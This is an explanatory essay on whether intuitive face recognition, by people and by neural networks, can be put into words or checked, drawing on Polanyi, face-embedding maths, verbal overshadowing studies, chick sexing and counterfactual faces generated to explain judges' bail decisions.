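# Intuitive face recognition in AI systems, and whether it can be put into words or checked

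## Recognising a face without being able to say how

Intuitive face recognition is the ability to identify a face without working through its features one by one. People do this at a glance with relatives and film stars, but when asked how, they can usually say little more than "something about the eyes". Neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, now make the same kind of judgement, and those numbers are not recognisable as reasons either.

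People want both to articulate such a judgement and to check it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Articulation* means stating in words which features a recognition rests on, well enough for someone else to use the statement. *Checking* means establishing whether a recognition is correct, whether or not anyone can explain how it came about. For example, a fingerprint can confirm that a witness picked out the right man without showing what the witness noticed about his face.

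### The invented celebrities of 2017

In October 2017, Karras, Aila and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia presented a network that makes photographs of people who do not exist (*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, 2017). They started with CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. Their software cleaned up each picture, cropped it around the eyes and mouth and scored its image quality, and they kept the best 30,000. The network learned from these pictures alone, without the names of the people in them. Jaakko Lehtinen, a member of the team, said in Scientific American's *Spot the Fake* that they chose faces because people find it very easy to judge whether a generated face has succeeded, having practised on faces all their lives.

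Viewers found the generated faces familiar. According to Electronic Design's *Nvidia employs AI to create faux celebrity photos*, Cade Metz and Keith Collins of The New York Times thought that one invented woman looked like Jennifer Aniston, or else like Selena Gomez, "But not exactly." The passage includes no description of the features that made her look like either woman. Engadget's *Neural network creates photo-realistic images of fake celebs* (2017) called the faces a "creepy meld of a-list mugs". Some had obvious faults, such as the missing eyebrow and misplaced teeth noted in MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Fake Celebrities Dreamed Up by AI* (2017). Such faults are no longer a dependable sign of a fake (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*).

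A person who sees Aniston in a generated image is making a different kind of judgement from a network that attaches a celebrity's name to an image. Commercial software was already naming celebrities when Nvidia's faces appeared. Fortune (2017) reported in June that Amazon's image service, which could already tell whether a face was smiling or wearing glasses, could now also identify well-known people.

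In *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, an undated thread on a Google developer forum, a reply suggests that a prompt as plain as "beautiful woman" often produces a face like a famous actor's, which then triggers a safety filter. If the reply is right, the user and the filter both responded to a likeness in the same picture, though not necessarily to the same features of it.

### Four questions about a likeness

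One can ask of either judgement whether the likeness is really there. *Likeness* means an image's resemblance to a particular person, as judged by people or measured by a recognition network. With an ordinary photograph, one can appeal to the fact of who sat for it. Nobody sat for an invented face, so the claim that it looks like Aniston can only mean that it is closer to pictures of her than to pictures of other people. One can test this by asking viewers who have not heard the claim, or by measuring the resemblance with a recognition network.

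Some generated faces plainly show a person from the training photographs. *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) shows images from a network trained on part of the VGGFace2 photo collection, and many of them are new views of a person in those photographs. Karras and colleagues checked their own results for copying by printing generated faces above the nearest training photographs. They measured nearness with a general-purpose image network, so the search found pictures with similar facial features, and readers still have to decide by eye whether two pictures show the same person. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024), a recognition network first compares every generated face with every training face, and people then inspect the closest pairs.

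However, recognition networks can disagree. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used five recognition networks to compare 69,372 images generated by StyleGAN2, a later Nvidia network, with 57,094 real ones. They found limited leakage of real identities into the generated faces, and the five networks disagreed. A viewer's sense of familiarity is even weaker evidence. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports that Miller and colleagues suggested synthetic faces seem more average and more familiar to people than real ones. If so, a face could feel familiar without resembling anyone in particular.

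Even if a likeness is real, the person who sees it has no special authority over which features produce it. That is a question about causes, and answering it means finding out which changes to the image would destroy the likeness and which would preserve it.

A description passes the ability to recognise faces on to someone else if that person could not pick out the right faces before hearing it but can afterwards. When a viewer or a network gives a reason for a choice, whether that reason was the one actually used is a separate question.

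Someone can recognise a likeness correctly and still be wrong about what produces it. Suppose Clara looks at a generated portrait, thinks at once of an actor called Holt, and says the jaw reminds her of him. Twenty people who have not heard her also name Holt, so the likeness is there. A retoucher then gives the portrait another man's jaw, and Clara still sees Holt. When the retoucher restores the jaw and moves the eyebrows apart, neither Clara nor anyone else sees the likeness any more. The eyebrows were producing it, so Clara's reason was wrong, though she gave it in good faith.

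Her friend Tom has never seen Holt. Using her tip, he looks for that jaw in a hundred portraits from the same source and finds most of the ones that other people call Holt, because the jaw and the eyebrows happen to occur together in this batch. Clara's match was correct and her explanation helped Tom, but she has still not put her recognition into words, because it does not rest on the jaw. Anyone who looked only at her match, or only at Tom's score, would have believed her explanation. A batch in which the jaw and the eyebrows varied separately would have exposed the mistake.

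### How a network compares two faces

A recognition network turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, the *face embedding*. Some papers, among them Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, call it a template. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, built a network at Google that produces 128 numbers per face. Their training procedure works on three pictures at a time: an anchor, another picture of the same person, and a picture of somebody else. With *d* for the squared distance between two embeddings, it adjusts the network until, as far as possible,

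*d*(anchor, same person) + 0.2 < *d*(anchor, other person).

The 0.2 in the condition is a safety margin. The system can use any feature of the pixels that helps to satisfy the condition, which doesn't specify noses or eyebrows, and nobody has to know which features it uses. Most of the experiments used between 100 and 200 million face images of about eight million people.

Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, but three numbers are enough to show the comparison. Say that a network gives the generated portrait the embedding (2, 2, 1), a photograph of Holt (2, 1, 2), and a photograph of a different actor (1, −2, 2). Each list describes an arrow in space, and each of these arrows has length 3, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. One multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides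 by the two lengths:

- portrait and Holt: (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89
- portrait and the other actor: (2×1 + 2×(−2) + 1×2) / (3×3) = 0

Identical directions give 1, a right angle gives 0 and opposite directions give −1. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and the system reports a match for any pair that scores above it. The portrait therefore matches Holt but not the other actor. The error rate depends on the threshold and the network, and it has to be measured.

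Schroff and colleagues used distance instead of cosine, but this makes little difference. They scaled every embedding to length 1, so the squared distance between two embeddings equals 2 minus twice their cosine. The portrait's squared distance is 0.22 from Holt and 2 from the other actor. They note that a threshold of 1.1 would sort every pair correctly in one set of example pairs with varied poses and lighting. Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, used the angle in training by adding a margin to it.

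The toy sum also shows where the match comes from. The first number in each list contributes 4 of the 8 points, and the other two contribute 2 each. But nobody assigned the first number a meaning, and it may not have a single one. It could depend partly on the jaw, partly on the eyebrows and partly on the lighting. Someone could therefore see the whole calculation and still be unable to tell Tom what to look for.

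### Networks that make faces and networks that talk about them

A *generator* works in the other direction, turning a list of numbers or a text prompt into an image. The Nvidia generator takes 512 random numbers and builds up a picture from 4 by 4 pixels to 1024 by 1024. A second network, the discriminator, scores how closely the generated images resemble real photographs, and training uses these scores to correct the generator. The researchers discard the discriminator after training. The two networks together are called a generative adversarial network, the GAN of the paper's title.

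The *latent space* is the space of all the number lists from which a generator makes its images. If each list had three numbers instead of 512, (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) might give the portrait of Holt, and (0.3, −1.1, 0.8) might give a man who could be his brother. A face embedding is a different list, which a recognition network computes from a finished picture, and its numbers need not correspond one by one to those in the latent list.

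People can move through a latent space towards a face they have in mind without describing it. In *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity*, Suchow, Peterson and Griffiths (2018) trained generators on 3,353 portraits that the artist Angèlica Dass had taken to record the range of human skin tones. In each round of a search, the program made small random changes to a starting point in the latent space and displayed the resulting portraits. Ten people ranked these by resemblance to a target, such as Barack Obama, and the program averaged the rankings and moved the starting point towards the portraits that ranked highest. The researchers report that after ten rounds the search had found the target's region of the space. They show the portraits but give no test in which new viewers named the person, so readers have to judge the success partly by eye. Still, the participants guided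 the search only by judging which portraits looked more like the target, without saying why.

A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. It converts patches of the image into tokens, the units it also uses for words, and composes its answer from both. Given the portrait of Holt, the recognition network returns 0.89, while a vision-language model can return a sentence such as "This is Holt; note the strong jaw." As with Clara's remark, the name may be correct even though the stated reason played no part in the recognition. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some grounds for caution. In its tests, models had to pick which of four faces showed the same person as a reference picture. Comparing the models' internal states directly gave more correct matches than their written answers did, and the gap was larger for invented faces than for celebrities.

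### Four views and three disputes

Some people think this kind of recognition cannot be put into words. Their view goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used the term *tacit knowledge* for what a person knows and can use but cannot express. Opponents think the hidden cues are ordinary features of the image that researchers can find and name with the right instruments. Others hold that tests can establish whether a recognition is correct even if nobody ever learns how it came about. Still others think face generators learn types rather than persons, so a viewer who sees Aniston in an invented face may be responding to a type of face that Aniston happens to have.

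The parties disagree about whether a network's embedding divides into parts that have names, as Todorov and colleagues claim to have shown, or whether the meaning is spread across all the numbers. They also disagree about whether a model that names a face can describe how it recognised it, or only produces the sort of reason people usually give. Clara's explanation about the jaw convinced both her and Tom, so the parties also need to agree on how to test an explanation and what result would count against it.

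## The view that such knowledge cannot be put into words

### From the features to the face

The philosopher Michael Polanyi opens *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and his first example is recognising a face. He uses the same example in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), where he says that we can recognise someone we know among a million people but usually cannot tell how.

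Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, based his explanation on a distinction between two kinds of awareness. We have *focal* awareness of what we attend to, and only *subsidiary* awareness of what we rely on while attending to something else. A blind man with a new stick feels it jerk against his palm. Once he has learned to use it, he feels the kerb at the far end instead. He still relies on the jerks, but he attends from them to the kerb. Polanyi thought we attend from the features of a face to the person in the same way.

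The two kinds of awareness interfere with each other. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt, and a word loses its meaning for anyone who repeats it twenty times while listening to the sound. A feature also looks different when isolated from the face. A woman who tries to list the features by which she recognises her brother must look at them one at a time, which is not how she uses them when she recognises him. Polanyi thought that only some of these clues are unconscious. Some are too faint to notice, but others are in plain view and we simply don't focus on them.

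Polanyi pointed out that almost any description of a man fits millions of others, although we could tell him from all of them at a glance. To show how much detail this takes, he described a kit that the British police used, a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness chose the slides closest to the face she remembered, and the police assembled a picture from them. With 110 slides for each of five features, such a file could produce about 16 billion faces. Even so, Polanyi thought the picture could serve only as one clue among others. Even a real photograph is sometimes not enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

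The kit is nevertheless a concession that pictures can convey some of a likeness where words fail. A witness who cannot describe a chin can still choose one from a tray of slides, and a stranger can use the result to look for the man. An officer could even convey the likeness in words by telephoning the slide numbers to another station with the same file. How much of a face people can put into words therefore depends partly on the vocabulary they share.

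The kit does not teach anyone to recognise faces. In the 1966 paper, Polanyi held that neither words nor pictures can teach a student to identify a disease or a rock, and that the student has to discover by his own effort something the teacher could not tell him.

### Two half-faces that make a third person

If a feature looks different inside a face, people should find it hard to judge one part of a face while ignoring the rest. Young and colleagues tested this by joining the top half of one celebrity's face to the bottom half of another's and asking people to name the top half. According to *From Global-to-Local?*, people were slower when the halves were aligned than when they were misaligned, because the aligned halves formed a new, unfamiliar face. This delay is called the *composite face effect*. A lack of information cannot explain it, because both arrangements showed the same top half.

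The effect also occurs with strangers' faces, when people judge whether two top halves are the same. *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing* adopts a definition of holistic processing that fits both versions, which is that people cannot help taking in the parts they are supposed to ignore. *The composite face effect is robust against perceptual misfit* describes a related case in which Bill Clinton's eyes, nose and mouth are placed inside Al Gore's hair, ears and outline. Viewers find it hard to tell that the inner features are Clinton's.

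This is good evidence for part of Polanyi's account. It also suggests a weakness in the police kit, since the witness chooses each slide alone and then sees it among features that change how it looks. But it is evidence only against descriptions that list the parts separately. A description can also include how the parts relate to one another, as the experimenters' did when they stated that the new face appears when these two halves are aligned.

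### Whether describing a face spoils the memory of it

Polanyi's remarks about the pianist suggest that describing a face might make it harder to recognise. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported an experiment that seemed to show this. As *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* recounts, participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Half then described the robber, before everyone tried to pick him out of eight photographs. Those who had described him did worse. Psychologists call this effect *verbal overshadowing*.

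Later studies also found the effect, including a large 2014 replication in which the researchers registered their method in advance. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* used materials other than the original video and reports fewer correct identifications after a description in both age groups. *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* (Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart, 2013) reports the effect in adults and in children from the age of seven.

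According to a rival account, describing a face leaves the memory intact but makes people less willing to pick anyone from a line-up. Someone who has just struggled to describe a robber, for example, may decide to pick nobody. If the robber is always in the line-up, both accounts predict fewer correct choices, so experimenters also need line-ups without the robber to tell the accounts apart.

Suppose witnesses see a single photograph, either of the robber or of an innocent man, and say whether it is him. Without a description, 60% say yes to the robber and 20% say yes to the innocent man. A standard measure of how well people tell the two apart is

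*d′* = *z*(correct yes) − *z*(false yes),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Here *d′* is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. After a description, correct answers drop to 45%. If false ones drop to 11%, *d′* is still 1.1: the witnesses have become more cautious and remember as much as before. If false ones stay at 20%, *d′* falls to about 0.7, and the witnesses have become worse at telling the men apart.

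Most early studies used only line-ups that contained the culprit, so their main result fits either account. The kind of mistake people make is more informative. According to *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, people who have described the face typically choose a wrong person more often, rather than answering "not present", a pattern that caution alone would not produce.

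*Remembering Social Events* gives a third explanation for why people choose worse after describing a face. On this account, their memory of the face is unchanged, but describing it makes them look at faces detail by detail, and they keep doing so during the test. Dehon and colleagues found no link between how accurately people described a face and how accurately they later identified it, which is some evidence against the idea that a bad description overwrites the memory.

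Describing a face can also help. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, analysed data they had collected in 2012 and 2013 from 209 students, leaving out 31 who performed at or below chance. After each face disappeared, the students had 30 seconds to describe it or do arithmetic. They then played Sudoku for five minutes and tried to pick out the old faces from new ones, with the faces shown from a different angle. Students who had described none of the faces scored a *d′* of 0.41. Those who had described one of the two sets of faces scored 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the set.

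Timing may explain some of the conflict. Weatherford and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham, who found that overshadowing effects were small and more likely when the test came straight after the description. Describing the face was more likely to help after a longer wait. This fits Polanyi's view better than overshadowing alone would, because he thought focusing on a face's separate features makes us lose sight of the whole for a time, but deepens our understanding once we put them together again.

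None of this settles whether the descriptions contain the information people use to recognise a face. In the 2026 analysis, describing a man's character helped as much as describing his features. One student wrote that a man "runs a pizza shop or GameStop", which may help the student remember the face but gives a police officer very little to look for.

### What a description can carry

A more direct test is to give the description to someone else. In two earlier experiments, people working from a description chose the right face from five only 27% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and from ten only 23% of the time. *Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022) suggested that people may have done poorly partly because they could not ask the describer questions. In its experiment, 51 pairs of students sat on either side of a screen. Each student saw one photograph,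 and each pair had to decide by talking whether the two photographs showed the same person.

The pairs were right 72.5% of the time, against 81.3% for students who could see both photographs. The pairs did as well as those students when the photographs showed the same person, but worse when they showed different people (57.8% against 77.0%). Tyler and colleagues suggest that when one student described a feature, the other tended to agree that the face on their own screen had it too.

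In their next study, 36 people wrote descriptions of ten young men, and 410 others used these to pick out each man from four similar faces. The photograph of him was one the writer had not seen. Readers chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They were right 65% of the time with descriptions by super-recognisers, people with exceptional skill at identifying faces, and 59.6% of the time with descriptions by ordinary writers. A third study used only the descriptions that had worked best or worst, and readers were still right 42.7% of the time with the worst.

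So words can convey a good deal about a face, though Polanyi's remark about millions of people may still be true. If each yes-or-no distinction halves the field, singling out one face from four takes two distinctions, and one from a million takes about twenty. Nobody in these experiments had to supply that many. The writers also had an unfamiliar face in front of them, whereas Polanyi was mainly concerned with faces we already know. And a description that works may not mention how its writer recognises the man, as Clara's tip about the jaw showed.

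### From people to networks

In *Polanyi's Revenge*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati extends the argument to machines. People have no conscious theory of how they recognise faces, so programmers had no rules to write down. Progress came when labelled pictures became plentiful and networks could learn the patterns from them. But he argues that when a system builds its own representations from raw data, there is little reason to expect people to be able to interpret its reasoning.

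Kambhampati does not object to learning faces this way, and thinks it was fruitless to insist on rules for recognizing them. But he complains that researchers now refuse to use explicit knowledge that people do have. He notes that one team had a network learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple.

He gives a good explanation of why engineers turned to examples, but the resulting network need not be as hard to explain as a person. It is trained on pictures of faces labelled by person, and these don't contain the obstacle Polanyi described, which is that people lose hold of a clue when they attend to it. An engineer can stop a network halfway through a comparison and read any number in it without disturbing the result. The engineer can also change that number and run the comparison again.

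One of Kambhampati's own examples also suggests that people can sometimes describe what a learned system responds to. A commercially approved system for detecting melanoma made mistakes when harmless moles had surgical skin markings next to them. The system had learned from data and gave no account of what it was responding to, but researchers were still able to identify the markings as something that misled it.

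Thalmann (2026) also separates the two cases in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. He grants that a trained network may have a thin kind of know-how, shown in its performance. But he argues that "opacity alone is not tacitness", and denies that a network has tacit knowledge in Polanyi's full sense, because it optimises a mathematical quantity and does not mean anything by the result.

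### Explicit and understandable

Even with human knowledge, other people may be able to state a rule that the person using it cannot. Polanyi himself cited an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The participants soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but could not identify those syllables when questioned. Their knowledge was tacit, but the experimenters had chosen the syllables and could have listed them.

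Polanyi accepted that researchers might find out how we balance on a bicycle, but he replied that we knew how to ride before they did, and he denied that the finding would replace the skill. In the 1966 paper he gives the rule for staying upright: a rider who is tipping over must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. At twice the speed and the same tilt, the radius must be four times as large. Nobody learns to ride by doing this arithmetic, even though anyone can follow it. But this shows only that the rule is too slow to apply while riding. It could still be a correct account of what riders do, and a rule for recognising a face could likewise be correct even if applying it took half an hour and a ruler.

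Polanyi also argued more broadly that every rule needs somebody to understand and apply it, so "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". If this is right, it applies to a soup recipe as much as to a face, and gives no reason to think that faces are especially hard to describe. Preston (2022) argues more generally that Polanyi was wrong to see a common pattern in all the problems to which he applied his theory.

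A network raises a difficulty that the bicycle rule does not, because its knowledge is already explicit in one sense. Its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and the program that uses them completely specify how it turns a picture into an embedding. Copying the file to another computer transfers the whole skill in moments, without further training, whereas no human expert can pass on a skill this way.

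Yet reading the file, like following the three-number sum for Holt, does not tell a person what to look for in a face. Suppose Tom works through a printout of a ten-million-weight network by hand, using each weight once, at one multiplication a second. After about 116 days without sleep, he gets a score of 0.89 for the portrait and Holt. That is the right answer, but he still could not say whether the score would hold if the eyebrows were changed, unless he worked through the altered picture for another 116 days. An understandable account would let him predict the effect of the change without repeating the calculation.

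Polanyi came close to this distinction in an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge*. He imagined a student of anatomy who has a map of the body in a thousand thin slices. The slices fully determine where every organ lies, he wrote, but the student would still not know the arrangement. He called the arrangement ineffable, but the slices specify it completely. They make it explicit without making it understandable, so the student needs a different description of the same body, such as "the liver lies under the diaphragm, mostly on the right".

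Only a modest version of Polanyi's thesis therefore survives. A person or a network can recognise a face correctly without being able to give the reason, and a complete specification of the process may explain nothing to a human reader. Neither point shows that the features cannot be described. That stronger claim requires showing that every accurate description of them is too long or complicated for a person to use. Whether this is true depends on the particular face and network. Introspection cannot settle it, as when Polanyi's reader tries to say how she knows her brother.

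## The view that the hidden cues can be found and named

Many of Polanyi's critics accept that experts often cannot say how they reach a judgement. But they argue that the judgement must depend on something visible, and that an outsider with the right method can identify it.

### A minute's instruction in sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a cockerel's comb appears only about a month after hatching, so professional sexers look at the chick's genital opening for half a second or less. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

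Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for the cue that expert chick sexers use. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without discovering how the males differed from the females. The researchers then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. The researchers compared the beads and found they were convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

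They then asked 36 students and academics with no experience of the task to sort the 18 pictures. Half of them next spent about a minute reading instructions on how to find the bead and how its shape differs by sex. A male's looks round like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. This group's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% when they sorted the pictures again in a new order. People who repeated the test without the instructions went from 59% to 54.1%, so practice does not explain the improvement.

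Five professionals scored only 72% on the same pictures, which over-represented rare and difficult types. A sexer with a live chick can also squeeze the bead to see its shape better, so the result doesn't mean that the students could do the professionals' job. The professionals estimated that it took 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and several years to learn all the rare types, for which the simple rule may fail.

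The instructions worked, but so did Clara's tip about the jaw, even though it was wrong about her own recognition. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the professionals used the shape of the bead. Before the instructions, the pictures that novices found hard had little relation to those that professionals found hard (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. All five professionals also misjudged a female whose bead looked convex because of the camera angle, as expected if they were judging by its shape. Five people are a small sample, but these results would be a strange coincidence if the professionals were using an unrelated cue.

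### The features that change who a face seems to be

Sexing chicks is easier to explain than recognising faces because there are only two possible answers and one difference is enough to tell most chicks apart. Earlier research on faces mostly compared a few features. According to *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, that research ranked the eyes as most important, followed by the mouth and nose, but later studies suggested that eyebrows might matter even more than eyes.

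Abudarham and Yovel (2016), in *Reverse engineering the face space*, started with a list of 20 features, including lip thickness, eye colour and jaw width. They asked 55 students to rate photographs of 100 unfamiliar white men, with each student rating four of the features. This gave every face a list of 20 numbers, each with a name from the start, unlike the numbers in a face embedding. To compare two faces, the researchers added up their differences on all 20 features. Other people judged the pairs with the smallest totals to be much more alike than those with the largest (4.2 against 1.8 on a six-point scale).

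The researchers ranked the features by how much people agreed about them. If one person thinks a man has thick lips, for example, others usually think so too, but people agree much less about whether his eyes are far apart. Lip thickness ranked highest, followed by hair colour, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. Eye distance and mouth size were at the bottom.

Agreement alone does not show that people use a feature to identify anyone, so the researchers altered the faces. They took 15 new faces from the same set and used Photoshop to replace either five high-ranked or five low-ranked features with those of other men. They then asked 48 people to rate whether an altered picture and a different photograph of the original man showed the same person, from 1 for definitely the same to 6 for definitely different. They converted the ratings into a score:

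(altered pair − same-person pair) / (different-person pairs − same-person pair).

Suppose people give an average rating of 2 to two ordinary photographs of one man, 5 to photographs of different men, and 3.5 to the altered pair. The score is (3.5 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 0.5, so the alteration has made the man look halfway to being a different person.

Changing the high-ranked features as much as possible gave an average score of 1.03, which means that people took the altered face for a different man. Changing the low-ranked features gave 0.47. In a third version, the high-ranked features came from randomly chosen men. This changed the 20 ratings less in total than the low-ranked changes did, but the score was still 0.92, so the low-ranked changes didn't score lower because they were too small to see.

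The researchers also suggest that some features matter more for identifying a person because they look similar from different angles. When people compared a face seen from the front with one turned to the side, agreement fell most for jaw width, chin shape, nose size, nose shape and the proportions of the face. It fell less for most of the high-ranked features, such as eyebrow thickness.

This experiment avoids one of Polanyi's difficulties, because the judges looked at whole faces and did not have to attend to separate features. But a score of 0.47 is well above zero, so the low-ranked features matter too. The researchers also changed five features at a time, so they did not show how much each one contributed. They warn that the ranking may not apply to other groups. Hair colour, for example, varies little among Asian or African faces.

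The men in these photographs were strangers to the participants, but *Critical features for face recognition* (2019) reports that people use the same features for familiar and unfamiliar faces. Abudarham and Yovel report the same for recently learned faces in *Same critical features are used for identification of familiarized and unfamiliar faces*. In *Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features* (2021), Abudarham, Bate and colleagues extended the finding to people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces and to people who are exceptionally good at it. If both groups use the same features, a list of those features does not explain why one group is so much better. The difference might lie in how precisely people see the features or how they combine them.

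The evidence on whether recognition networks use these features is mixed. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, varied the pictures used to train networks. They report that sensitivity to the critical features emerged along with the ability to classify faces by identity and to recognize them from different viewpoints. But Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, found that two recognition networks responded more to changes in spacing, such as the distance between the eyes, than to swapping in another person's eyes or mouth. Eye distance came near the bottom of the human ranking. The two results don't contradict each other outright, because the effect of moving the eyes depends on how far they are moved, but the human ranking may not hold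 for every network.

### Predicting a judge's decision from a photograph

Abudarham and Yovel could test only the 20 features on their list. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to look for features that nobody has thought of. They studied how faces influence a judgement other than recognition. Within a day or two of an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, this decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

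The researchers collected records and mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for arrests between January 2017 and January 2020. They trained a network on 22,696 cases to predict from the mug shot alone whether the judge detained the defendant. They tested it on 9,604 cases involving other defendants, of whom judges had detained 23.3%. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal accepted their article, then repeated the main analyses on those cases and got similar results.

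Given a detained and a released defendant picked at random, the network scores the detained one higher 62.5% of the time. A model that also uses the charge, criminal record, age and gender does so 78% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, the photograph supplies 12.5 of the 28 points gained, or about 45%. Measured by *R²*, the share of the variation in one quantity that others account for, the photograph supplies about a quarter of the full model's predictive power. Total predictive power is small on either measure, and the network's prediction accounts for only about 3% of the variation in judges' decisions. Still, judges detained defendants in the top quarter of its predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter.

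The network predicts judges' decisions, and Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that it does not show who is likely to commit a crime. It might have been responding only to things that researchers already knew about. To check, they took each defendant's gender, age and race from official records, and paid people to rate skin tone and four traits that psychologists had linked to judgements of faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness.

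They also wanted to control for anything people could recognise but not name, so they showed participants pairs of mug shots matched for gender, race and age, and asked which defendant the judge had detained. Participants earned money for correct answers and learned the right answer after each pair, but were right only 51.4% of the time.

Together, the known characteristics and these guesses accounted for 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone accounted for 19.5%. When the network's prediction rose by one percentage point, the actual detention rate rose by 0.70 points on average, and by 0.62 points even after the researchers controlled for all of these factors. So the network was using something else in the photographs that was related to the judges' decisions.

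### How to make a counterfactual face

Researchers often explain an image network with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect its output. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this with a network that estimated age, and the map highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map might show that the eyebrows matter without showing whether thicker ones raise or lower the predicted age.

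Comparing real mug shots does not help much either, because any two people differ in many ways unrelated to the prediction. The researchers needed pairs of *counterfactual faces*, generated faces altered just enough to change the network's output. They trained a generator on the mug shots, chose a random point in its latent space and measured how the predicted risk of detention changed as they moved away from it.

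Suppose the point has only three numbers. Raising the first by a tiny amount increases the predicted risk by two units, raising the second by the same amount reduces it by one, and changing the third has no effect. To increase the predicted risk as quickly as possible, the program raises the first number, lowers the second by half as much, and leaves the third alone. It repeats this hundreds of times to produce a finished picture, measuring the effects again at each new point because they may have changed.

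If *z* is the list of numbers, *G*(*z*) the picture that the generator makes from it and *m* the network's prediction, each step in this simplified version is

new *z* = *z* + *s* × (the gradient of *m*(*G*(*z*)) with respect to *z*).

The gradient is the list of effects, (2, −1, 0) in the example, and *s* sets the size of the step. Subtracting the step instead of adding it reduces the predicted risk. Changing the pixels directly in this way is also possible, but the result soon stops looking like a face. The generator keeps the picture realistic because it makes only pictures that resemble its training photographs.

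In one example, the program produced two versions of a man, with predicted risks of 13% and 41%. People could compare two similar pictures instead of trying to interpret the network's calculations. But the method can show only what the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to vary the shape of the ears, for instance, the pairs will not reveal that ears matter.

### Putting a name to the difference

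To name the differences, the researchers recruited people who knew nothing about how the model worked. They worried that they would read their own ideas into the differences if they named them themselves, and compared this risk to the way people interpret inkblots in a Rorschach test.

They first tested the method with age, where they knew the answer. Participants saw 50 pairs of faces that the program had made younger or older, without being told what the difference was. After each guess, they learned whether they had chosen the right face. After ten practice pairs, they picked the older face 97.8% of the time. When the researchers asked them to describe the difference, 81.5% of the reports mentioned age or hair colour.

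They then showed 54 people pairs that differed in predicted detention and asked which person the judge would detain. At first the participants did little better than chance. After 30 pairs, they were right 67% of the time, whereas people shown real mug shots had barely beaten chance. When asked what they had noticed, they used words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". Three assistants who did not know the findings grouped the answers and found that nearly 40% of participants had mentioned how *well-groomed* the defendant looked.

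The participants could have agreed and still been wrong, so the researchers asked 343 other people to rate grooming in 32,881 real mug shots on a nine-point scale. The network did predict a lower risk of detention for better-groomed defendants, by 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation (about one point on the scale) in grooming.

To find a second feature, the researchers had to stop grooming from dominating the pairs. They trained another predictor on detained and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and used it to make new pairs. They acknowledge that some of these still seemed to differ slightly in grooming and perhaps in age. Of the 52 people who saw them, about 22% described one face as wider, rounder or fuller, a feature the researchers called *heavy-faced*. Raters then judged this feature in real mug shots, and the network predicted that people with heavier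 faces were less likely to be detained.

Both features also helped to predict the judges' decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the quarter with the heaviest faces than for the quarter with the least heavy. The evidence is stronger for heavy faces. When the analysis included the known characteristics and both new features, one extra point of heaviness still went with a detention rate 2.2 percentage points lower, almost the same as without the controls. The difference for one point of grooming fell from 2.0 percentage points to 1.0 and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

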